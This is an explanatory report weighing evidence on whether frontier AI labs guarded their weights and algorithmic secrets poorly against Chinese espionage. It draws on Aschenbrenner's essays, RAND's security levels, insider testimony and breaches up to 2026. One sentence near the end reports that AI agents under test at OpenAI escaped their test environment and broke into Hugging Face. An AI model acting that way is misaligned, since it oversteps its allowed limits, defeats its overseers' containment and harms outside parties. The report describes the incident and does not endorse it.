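# The claim that frontier AI labs have only startup-grade security against Chinese espionage

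## What was claimed in 2024, and the terms needed to test it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, critics have argued that these companies guard their work no better than an ordinary technology startup, and that Chinese intelligence can steal whatever it wants from them. The fullest statement of this charge from that year is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, before the company dismissed him. *Situational Awareness* forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do knowledge work at or above the human level, could arrive by 2027. Aschenbrenner later ran an AI hedge fund, which lost most of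 its value in July 2026 (Stanciuc, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, 2026).

The chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, starts from the premise that the United States leads China in AI and could lose that lead through theft alone. A frontier model takes enormous sums and years of research to develop, but it could be stolen by copying a file or through an employee who knows enough. Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead of one or two years, unlike a lead of one or two months, would let a country slow down while it makes a dangerous system safe. The urgency of these arguments depends on AGI being close, and Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the 2027 forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. How well the labs guarded their work in 2024 does not depend on when AGI arrives.

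### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Aschenbrenner wants the labs to protect their model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and their algorithmic secrets (the unpublished methods for training better models).

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, explains that a thief who copies a model's weights needs only two other things to run it. These are enough computing power and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The report also explains why weights are easier to defend than an architecture. The weights file is very large, reaching terabytes, so a lab has a fair chance of noticing or blocking an attempt to copy it. Most employees who use a model never need to read the whole file, so a lab can limit them to a restricted interface. An architecture is far smaller, more people need to know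 it, and an engineer can memorise it.

Aschenbrenner considers protecting the secrets more urgent than protecting the weights, mainly because of timing. He concedes that a thief who took the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not gain much without the recipe behind it. But the methods labs were developing in 2024 would go into every later training run. These included reinforcement learning, synthetic data and other ways past the "data wall", the point at which labs run short of text to train on. He also points out that labs published nearly everything until about 2022, which left little to steal, but had since stopped. He therefore thinks the secrets needed AGI-level protection years before the weights did. He still opposes postponing work on securing the weights, because he thinks the necessary hardware and data centres take years to develop. The theft he fears most is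 of the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before it starts to speed up the field.

RAND addressed algorithmic secrets two years later. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with twenty experts and concluded that these secrets are far harder to contain than weights. They sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some can be explained in a short conversation. A secret method can also be worth more than any one model, because a thief can apply it to many models. But a training recipe is useless to an organisation without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, whereas stolen weights can be used at once.

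Aschenbrenner thinks such secrets can be kept. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and he points to quantitative trading firms, which keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less sure that knowledge can be limited to so few people, since many techniques are useless until engineers and technical staff across the company know them.

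### Five claims

*Lock Down the Labs* makes five claims that evidence could support or undermine. Each is an observation (something a person saw inside a lab), a public fact (something documented where others can check it) or an extrapolation (an inference from either).

1. In 2024 the security of the leading labs was about that of a "random startup". This is an observation at one lab, extended to the others.
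2. Chinese intelligence could get into the labs easily. This is an extrapolation from the labs' weakness and the known abilities of state hackers.
3. Key breakthroughs on the way to AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026. This is an extrapolation in the form of a forecast.
4. The algorithmic secrets are worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. This is an extrapolation from a measured trend.
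5. Only with government help can a lab protect its weights against a state determined to have them. This is an extrapolation that leans on the judgement of one unnamed expert.

None of the five was a public fact when Aschenbrenner wrote. But he cites public facts in support, including the arrest of a Google employee accused of stealing AI code and Google DeepMind's low rating of its own security.

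### RAND's five security levels

"Startup security" has no agreed meaning, since some startups have no security staff and others handle bank data. RAND's 2024 report provides a more precise scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop. RAND built the scale from interviews with about thirty experts, including eight senior information security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

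| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Rough size of the attack | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who try their luck with moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
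| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Access to weights only through a restricted interface; a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; occasional integrity tests of staff |
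| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Weights on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

A system at any of RAND's first four security levels can "likely" stop its attacker, but for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND offers its lists of measures as a rough calibration, and completing every item does not prove that a lab would withstand the attacker. The scale remains in use, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) bases its data-centre requirements on RAND's highest level.

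SL1 is the level on this scale closest to "startup-grade". RAND asked its experts how easily various attacks would succeed against an average technology company with only the security tools that everyone has, and it equated such a company with SL1. Security at this level reliably stops only the most trivial attackers. Aschenbrenner's own comparisons, however, do not all match SL1. He writes that the labs can barely hold off "scriptkiddies", novices who run attack tools that other people wrote, and a lab in that state would struggle to reach SL1. His phrase "good security for a startup" could describe a company at SL2. His comparison with a defence contractor "making bolts" does not correspond to any particular level.

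The scale makes such phrases checkable. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker mentions that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. A lab that does this fails SL2 on that point, however good its other defences are.

It also separates two charges that people often confuse. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, credits Aschenbrenner with the view that AI companies are "a long way from state-proof security". That would be true of a lab at SL3, which could not be expected to stop a state agency, but its security would still be well above a startup's. Evidence that a state could steal from a lab therefore does not show that the lab is at SL1.

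The level of security needed against China depends on the attacker. SL3 covers industrial espionage, such as a Chinese company bribing an engineer. A routine operation by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, calls for SL4, and only an all-out national effort calls for SL5. Aschenbrenner did not think China was making an all-out effort. The Chinese Communist Party, he writes, "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", meaning that it had not come to see AGI as decisive. He calls this the saving grace, because American security only has to stay ahead of Chinese effort as it grows. By his reasoning, the fair standard for 2024 was SL3 or SL4.

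RAND wrote its security scale for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up parallel levels for algorithmic secrets, and they note that a company might sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. A single grade for a lab can therefore hide a large gap between the two, and Aschenbrenner ranked the secrets as the greater concern.

### What would count as evidence

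Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, writes that in 2024 thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that the labs kept files on commercial online services that are easy to hack. His account is good evidence about OpenAI but much weaker evidence about the other labs. Accounts from those labs' employees would help, as would the companies' own documents, though companies have reasons to describe their defences favourably. If a lone hacker with a small budget reached a lab's sensitive systems, that lab fell short of SL2 at the time, but a lack of publicly known breaches may mean only that nobody noticed or reported one. Inspection by outsiders with full access would be better evidence than any of these. RAND counts verification among the four foundations of a working system in its study of how the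 nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce their security rules.

The most quoted words about Chinese access come from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, rather than from Aschenbrenner. Andreessen wrote in early March 2024 that Chinese penetration of the American labs would be "trivially easy", for instance by bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops. He also wrote that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, but he called this "My own assumption" in the text printed by Fortune (2024) and offered no evidence of a break-in. The post was part of a quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, who had defended the company's decision to publish less. Andreessen began by supposing, for the sake of discussion, that AI in 2024 resembled atomic research in 1943, and ended by calling for OpenAI to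 be nationalised. According to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, he then explained that he did not want the government to step in and had mostly meant to show the folly of keeping AI research closed.

Aschenbrenner quotes the passage with approval, but it fits poorly with the rest of his argument. If China already received everything each night, few breakthroughs would be left to leak over the following two years, and new measures would have no secrets left to protect. He himself argues that secrets were leaking through gossip, careless storage and poaching, and that a spy hardly needed an operation to collect them.

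Two findings could support the claim of easy access. One is that the labs were easy to enter, which hired testers or a successful attack by someone weaker than a state could show. The other is that Chinese agents did enter, for which the evidence would be indictments, forensic reports or official attributions. Refuting the claim is much harder. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intruders of this class usually stay hidden for years. A lack of public reports is therefore to be expected whether or not Chinese agents got in.

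Aschenbrenner writes in one place that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP", and in another that without better security in that period the labs "may well" do so irreversibly. If nothing important leaked by June 2026, the first forecast is wrong, but the second could still hold if the labs tightened their security in the meantime. Both forecasts require a breakthrough to have happened first, and he gives no test for which discoveries count as key.

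A strong Chinese model is poor evidence either way, because its makers could have read published papers, worked the method out themselves or used distillation, which means training on the answers of an American model. An unpublished method that investigators can trace from an American lab to a Chinese one would confirm the forecast. How the method reached the Chinese lab also matters. Aschenbrenner reports hearing from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed offers of senior jobs to nearly everyone who worked on Google's Gemini paper. That is hearsay, and even if it is accurate, a researcher taking know-how to a new employer counts as a leak in his sense but not as espionage in the usual sense.

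Aschenbrenner derives the figure of 10 to 100 times more computing power from a trend. He estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. At that pace, a factor of 10 takes two years and a factor of 100 takes four. He expects further gains from techniques that draw more ability out of an existing model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 that supports his yearly rate. It found that the computing power required halved about every eight months, a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 2.8 a year, which puts the factor of 10 at about 27 months. The trend also explains why he thinks leaks matter more than export controls on chips. He estimates that the controls raise China's computing costs perhaps threefold, an increase that one year's worth of stolen methods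 would cancel.

The weak step is treating all progress as secret progress. The trend was measured mostly over years of open publication, and a lab can lose to a thief only the advantage it gets from methods that others have neither read about nor rediscovered. Suppose that American labs improve their methods a hundredfold, and that half of this, counted in orders of magnitude, becomes public or is rediscovered. The secret part is then worth a factor of 10. Aschenbrenner attaches the condition "if they can defend their secrets", so his figure is the lead that good security would preserve. He does not say that China had already gained that much. The best evidence would be how much computing power Chinese and American developers need for models of equal ability, and how long new methods stay exclusive. The benefit of stolen methods also depends on the thief's hardware, since a tenfold gain on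 a small cluster may still amount to less than an American lab has.

The case for government help has the least support in the text. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed "high-level security expert" who thought that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights of an AGI if that were its first priority, and that reducing the probability to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". Nobody can check the expert's reasoning. RAND's published view is similar but milder. It states that SL5 was not achievable in 2024 and that reaching it would likely require assistance from the national security community, which could mean much less than a government project. RAND's experts disagreed widely. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

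Aschenbrenner thinks private companies could probably defend themselves against China's more ordinary economic espionage, and would need government help only against the all-out attack he expected later. A private lab that passed a realistic SL5 test without that help would refute him. Evidence that governments keep their own secrets poorly would make their help less useful, but it wouldn't refute his claim that labs need it.

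## What insiders said about security at OpenAI

The claim that labs had startup-grade security in 2024 rests mostly on accounts from people who had worked at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner and William Saunders, both former members of its Superalignment team, have described the company's security under their own names. Saunders, a researcher, testified before the US Senate in September 2024. Other employees, from OpenAI and elsewhere, spoke anonymously for a 2025 report on AI and national security.

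### The memo, the warning and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner gave his fullest account in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that accompanied the release of the essays in June 2024. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, what he called a "major security incident" prompted him to give the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. The human resources department then gave him an official warning, and by his account the HR person told him that it was racist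 and unconstructive to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised while he worked there, but disagreed with many of his later claims, including his description of its security. Her full statement appears in *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the Times story. OpenAI therefore accepts that he raised concerns internally. Her statement did not mention the HR warning or the remark about racism, for which Aschenbrenner is the only source. A month earlier, OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

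OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. The Information, a technology news site, learned from one unnamed person that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It could not find out what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the process began with a chat with a lawyer that soon turned adversarial. The lawyer asked what he thought about AI progress, how much security AGI would need and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter supporting Altman. He said OpenAI then went through his files and messages and found what it called a leak.

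According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that AGI would require. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster, and he said OpenAI staff shared safety ideas this way all the time. When he asked the company to identify the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He considered this already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year planning horizon when it launched the Superalignment team. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not at first remembered who received the document. It also objected to his conversations about policy with outsiders, including one in which he told someone at a think tank that AGI would become a government project. Aschenbrenner is the source for both sides of this dispute.

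The sharpest disagreement is about whether the memo led to Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He said OpenAI told him explicitly that it was firing him instead of warning him because he had already received a warning over the memo. Bourgeois said that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". The two accounts may be closer than they sound. By Aschenbrenner's account, the alleged leak prompted the dismissal and the earlier warning made the penalty heavier. A company could describe the same events by saying that it fired him for leaking, and that the earlier warning was for bypassing management, not for his opinions. Patel suggested a defence of this kind during the interview, but he found it odd that a company would treat its own board, whose job is to oversee it, as an outside party.

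Whichever account of the dismissal is right, it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI protected its models. OpenAI could have had excellent security and still fired a critic unfairly, and his memo could be right even if the dismissal was fair. The HR warning, if it happened as he describes, matters more for security, because employees who see a colleague punished for taking a security problem to the board will probably report fewer problems.

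### Which incident he meant

The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023, that Aschenbrenner sent the board his memo after this breach, and that he had alluded to the breach on the podcast. The next day, Morris (2024) wrote in the Fortune article *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that the breach "led" Aschenbrenner to send the memo. The known dates fit poorly with this link between the breach and the memo.

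| When | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging system | Two people who spoke to the New York Times |
| April 2023 | OpenAI's executives tell the staff about the breach | The same two people |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team | OpenAI |
| 2023, month unknown | Aschenbrenner writes his memo; a few weeks later comes the "major security incident", after which he goes to the board | Aschenbrenner |
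| About September 2023 | He writes the document that OpenAI later calls a leak | Aschenbrenner |
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI dismisses him | Both sides |

In Aschenbrenner's account, he was already at OpenAI and had finished the memo some weeks before the incident. But Bourgeois said that the company had dealt with the early 2023 breach, and had told its board, before he joined. Aschenbrenner's and Patel's statements about his arrival support her. They agreed that he belonged to the original Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced about three months after it told its staff about the breach. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, puts his time at the company at roughly a year. Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", the date when an employee first earns shares. Startups usually set this at one year, and if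 OpenAI did the same, he arrived in the spring of 2023 or later.

He has not given an exact starting date, so this is not conclusive. Patel's transcript once included a link for the incident, but an endnote now says the linked item was not the one Aschenbrenner meant, without identifying the right one. Bourgeois treated the 2023 breach as the incident he had described, but she was replying to a newspaper that had already connected the two. He may have meant the breach and misremembered the order of events, or he may have meant a separate incident that OpenAI has never disclosed. Because the identification is unproven, the breach does not confirm that his warning came true. The Star's shorter version of the story, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, leaves out OpenAI's remark about when he joined, so its readers had no reason to doubt the connection.

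### What he saw and what he heard

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner mixes things he could have seen at work with things other people told him. He writes that background checks were weak, that there were few internal barriers and that labs kept secrets on commercial web services. He has direct knowledge of all three at OpenAI, because an employee knows whether the company looked into his background, which internal documents he can open and which online services store them.

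Some of the details go beyond that knowledge. He writes that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but Patel put OpenAI's research staff at a couple of hundred, so the figure must include labs where Aschenbrenner had never worked. He could see that a document was on a commercial service, but he could not tell from using it how easy the service was to hack. He worked on alignment rather than security, so he probably knew little about the monitoring OpenAI's security staff did out of sight.

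He also told Patel that whenever he raised security, OpenAI's leaders replied that it was their number one priority, but that they put other things first as soon as basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs. He took part in these conversations, but whether a trade-off was reasonable depends on how valuable the secrets were and how soon AGI would arrive, and his views on both were very unusual.

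He judged the other labs as an outsider. He told Patel that Google "probably" had the best security because it could rely on its existing infrastructure. His evidence that even Google's security was weak came from public documents.

The story of ByteDance's recruiting emails and the unnamed expert's estimate came from other people. He is fairly careful to mark such hearsay, so a reader can discount it without rejecting the rest of his account. In the interview, for example, he repeated a story that OpenAI's leaders had once planned to start a bidding war for AGI between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. He added that he had heard this from several people, that it did not come from his time at OpenAI and that he had not seen the plan himself.

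Other lines in the essay are there for effect. He writes that a spy could just look through the labs' office windows, but gives no example of anyone learning a secret that way. His complaint that people talk too freely at San Francisco parties has more support. He told Patel that the same few people at these parties run the models at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) write that they were getting news of unreleased training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with no position at any lab. This is direct evidence that information leaked through gossip, although news that a training run is under way is much less valuable than knowing how to repeat it.

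### Saunders's testimony

William Saunders testified under oath that there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He said "employees" instead of "engineers" when he read the statement aloud to the senators. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), he worked at OpenAI for three years on the alignment team, which later became Superalignment, and resigned in February 2024 because he thought the company was not preparing adequately for the systems it wanted to build.

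Saunders did not claim that anyone had stolen anything. He did not give dates either, but OpenAI reportedly finished the main training of GPT-4 in 2022 and he left in February 2024, so the periods when GPT-4 was exposed must lie between the two. He was talking about complete AI systems, which chiefly means their weights, and did not discuss algorithmic secrets. He also did not explain the vulnerabilities, so outsiders cannot judge how much skill a thief would have needed.

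If Saunders is right, OpenAI's protection of its weights fell short of SL3, the RAND level meant to stop insiders, for long stretches of his time there. An intelligence service could have exploited this by recruiting or threatening any one of several hundred people. An outside hacker could have used the same vulnerabilities after getting in, for example by taking over an engineer's account, but Saunders did not say how hard getting in would have been. His testimony is therefore strong evidence of weak protection against insiders, but it does not show that OpenAI was at SL1.

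Saunders had good reason to choose his words carefully, because lying to Congress under oath is a crime. He was also an advocate, and wanted Congress to require outside testing and protect whistleblowers. He extended his criticism to the whole industry only on the ground that every lab has the same incentive to move fast. He predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but doubted it would be ready in time.

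The two named witnesses are not fully independent of each other. They worked on the same team at OpenAI, left within a few months of each other and made nearly the same complaint, that the company called security important but did not prioritise it. They may well have discussed it. Saunders does not mention the memo in his statement. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified at the same hearing and might have been able to confirm that board members received the memo, but she did not address this in her opening statement.

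### Anonymous insiders

Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over 12 months, including researchers and executives at leading labs, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. One former OpenAI researcher said that two weaknesses together would have let an employee access the weights of the company's most valuable model and copy them undetected. He said security staff and management knew about both but left them unaddressed for months, and he didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. His account is specific and concerns weaknesses he says he knew about at work, though Harris and Harris removed some of the technical detail before publication.

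Much of the other anonymous material in Harris and Harris is opinion. A researcher at an unnamed lab repeated a running joke among colleagues that they were "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on everything they did. The joke shows only what the staff suspected. Another former OpenAI researcher thought the company's leaders understood the danger and did not care, because the government would never punish them severely for bad security. He called this "just my guess" and said he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

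The most serious allegation comes from an earlier investigation by the same authors, which ran from 2022 to early 2024. Lab insiders told them that state actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The 2025 report gives no lab, date or model for these thefts, and does not explain how the insiders knew. It says later public reports justified the concerns, but none of the cases it lists is a theft of a lab's model weights. The allegation is therefore much weaker evidence than a vulnerability that an employee came across at work.

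Harris and Harris were more likely to hear from critics. They had spent four years building a network inside the labs, and many of the people who talked to them were already worried. During one lab tour, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and asked him to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research. Employees who thought their lab's security was good had much less reason to seek him out. Because the witnesses are anonymous, readers can't tell how many separate witnesses there are, or whether some of them have also spoken publicly. Harris and Harris also want the government to act.

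Other pressures keep insiders quiet. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Saunders attached to his testimony a June 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. So the small number of witnesses does not mean most employees were satisfied.

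Harris and Harris also report evidence that doesn't quite fit the harshest version of the charge. Several researchers told them that security at the labs had improved somewhat over the previous year, though it was still completely inadequate against a state. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the New York Times in 2024 that the company had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT and was still working to deepen its resilience. He must have known far more about its defences than any of the critics, but his job was also to reassure people, and his statements were too general for an outsider to check.

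### How far to trust Aschenbrenner

OpenAI offered to let Aschenbrenner keep shares worth close to a million dollars if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused because he wanted to be free to talk. He had also raised the problem inside the company, at some risk to his career, long before he had a public audience. He says that OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him, which would make it harder to dismiss him as a poor employee with a grudge. He admits that he was undiplomatic and probably annoying about security.

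But he told the story publicly only after the company had fired him, to an interviewer who introduced him as a friend. He knew one lab from the inside, for about a year. The memo is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether he listed specific weaknesses or made a general argument about China. He says he has discussed the dismissal with a few dozen former colleagues, all of whom called it insane. Fortune (2025) does count several former OpenAI employees among his critics, but they complained that he had no record in finance and was selling hype to investors. They did not dispute his account of OpenAI's security.

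His investment fund gave him a financial interest in how people received the essays. He did not hide this. His biographical note, which Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) printed with a summary of the essays, says that he had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and by October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Such a fund attracts money when investors believe that AGI is close and enormously valuable, and a vivid story about Chinese spies trying to steal its secrets encourages that belief. He therefore had a motive in June 2024 to make the danger sound as dramatic as he could.

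That motive cannot explain the memo. He wrote it in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI and was waiting for his first shares in the company, and criticising its security to the board could only put those shares at risk. There is also evidence for the memo beyond his own account. The New York Times reported that he had sent it to the board, and Bourgeois confirmed that he had raised concerns while he worked there. The fund could have influenced how he described the memo a year later, but that cannot be checked without the memo's text.

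## Known breaches and outside tests of the labs

The former employees described weaknesses that a thief could have used, while break-ins show what an outsider actually reached. The best-documented cases at OpenAI and Anthropic are three intrusions, two entries by outside security testers and one arrest. Only one of these, the breach of an OpenAI employee forum in early 2023, happened before Aschenbrenner published his essays.

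### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's employee forum

In early 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's messaging system and took details about the design of the company's AI systems from an online forum where staff discussed their newest technology. Two anonymous sources told the New York Times, in a July 2024 story reprinted by The Star, that the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the hacker apparently obtained no training data, algorithms or customer data. The hacker could have taken design details without obtaining algorithms, because a forum post can reveal the idea behind a method without including the code.

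OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach but did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they thought the hacker was acting alone and knew of no link to a foreign state. OpenAI did not report the breach to the FBI or other law enforcement. The only public judgement about who the hacker was therefore comes from OpenAI, which has not explained how it reached that judgement or discovered the breach.

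If the executives were right, a private individual reached the kind of material that Aschenbrenner thought more urgent to protect than the weights. A lab at SL2 should be able to stop a lone professional with up to $10,000. Nobody has said what this hacker spent, but a private individual probably had little more than that. The breach is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI guarded its internal discussions poorly in early 2023. It is much weaker evidence about how well OpenAI guarded the weights, which were in other systems. The hacker may have tried and failed to reach those systems, or may never have tried.

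A lab that reasons as the executives did will stay silent about stolen research ideas, the kind of theft that Aschenbrenner feared most in 2024. Customers expect a company to tell them when it loses their data, but nobody outside the lab has a similar claim to hear about a stolen idea.

### Unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It limited access to about forty technology firms and other institutions, which were to use the model for defence. A group in a private Discord channel told Bloomberg that they had gained access to the model that same day, according to Tech Brew (2026). The channel's members collect information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's summary of Bloomberg's 21 April report.

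One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, which gave the group part of the access it needed. Fortune (2026) reports that the group then guessed where Anthropic kept the model, using knowledge of the company's past practices. Other hackers had obtained that knowledge from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. When Bloomberg published its story, the group had used Mythos regularly for two weeks and still had access. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof. It had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

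Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The wording suggests Anthropic learned of the group from Bloomberg, though it may have noticed something earlier without saying so.

The group used the model but did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group by closing the connection. That would not work against someone who had stolen the weights. Nobody has publicly linked the Discord group to a government. But a foreign intelligence service that found the same opening could have used a powerful hacking tool for at least two weeks, and it would not have demonstrated its access to a journalist, as the group did.

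### The May 2026 supply-chain attack

In a software supply-chain attack, hackers corrupt a component that many companies download and build into their own programs. On 11 May 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP did this to TanStack, a free set of tools for building web applications. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*, the wider campaign compromised more than 170 software packages that day.

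OpenAI was among the victims, and disclosed this two days later. It reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had reached two employees' devices and some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI found that the attackers had taken a limited amount of credential material, such as the keys that programs use to log in to other systems, but no other information or code. It saw no sign that anyone had used the stolen credentials, or that the attackers had compromised customer data, its live systems or its intellectual property. It hired an outside forensics firm to help investigate, but the published conclusions are OpenAI's own. It did not connect the attack to any state.

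OpenAI's statement was unusually frank about why the malware got in. It said the company had been introducing stronger controls in stages after an earlier incident involving Axios, another widely used software component, and the two devices had not yet received the settings that would have blocked the download. OpenAI also had a practical reason to go public. The affected repositories contained the certificates that computers use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI, and replacing them meant asking every Mac user of its apps to update by 12 June.

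TeamPCP was going after many targets, and the malware searched for credentials rather than research. A more patient attacker on the same two devices might have read the code first and taken the credentials later. The attackers' aims may therefore have done as much as OpenAI's defences to keep the loss small.

### Hacktron's entry into OpenAI

Hacktron is a small firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. On 23 July 2026, three of its researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, found a weakness in Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's public community forum. They were taking part in OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. The community forum is separate from the employee forum that the hacker entered in 2023.

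The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to help them exploit the weakness, but it could not produce an exploit that worked against the real forum. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on the evening of 24 July, and by the next morning the researchers had broken into the forum's server.

Hacktron's researchers found that the forum's login records also worked for the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in there, including some OpenAI employees. The mistake was in OpenAI's own login system, not in Discourse. One employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was connected to the company's internal code. *Three Hackers Used Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (Wright, 2026) reports that Hacktron wrote it could in theory have reached the company's Slack messages and emails. The researchers instead used the employee's account to propose a harmless change to a documentation file, to prove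 they had got in, and reported the problem. The whole process took less than 72 hours.

Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's GitHub repository contains "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets", according to Deutscher (2026) in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. The newspaper's sources also said that the repository does not contain model weights, according to a summary by the Chinese journalist 张 in *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*.

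Accounts differ on how much the researchers read. Bradbury (2026) writes in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* that they deliberately avoided sensitive information. 张 reports that they read some files in the repository and stopped when they realised they might come across sensitive data. OpenAI's reply, as reported by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 in *三人团队、一个Claude，攻破OpenAI内部代码库* (2026), fits 张's account better. The company found that the researchers had read a limited amount of private code and information about the repository, but it found no wholesale access to its internal code.

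OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after Hacktron's report, cancelled the affected logins and paid the researchers $6,500. Earlier in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had also escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. After the two incidents, OpenAI temporarily moved a quarter of its production engineers to defensive work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that the resulting audit had found several serious problems, which the company fixed.

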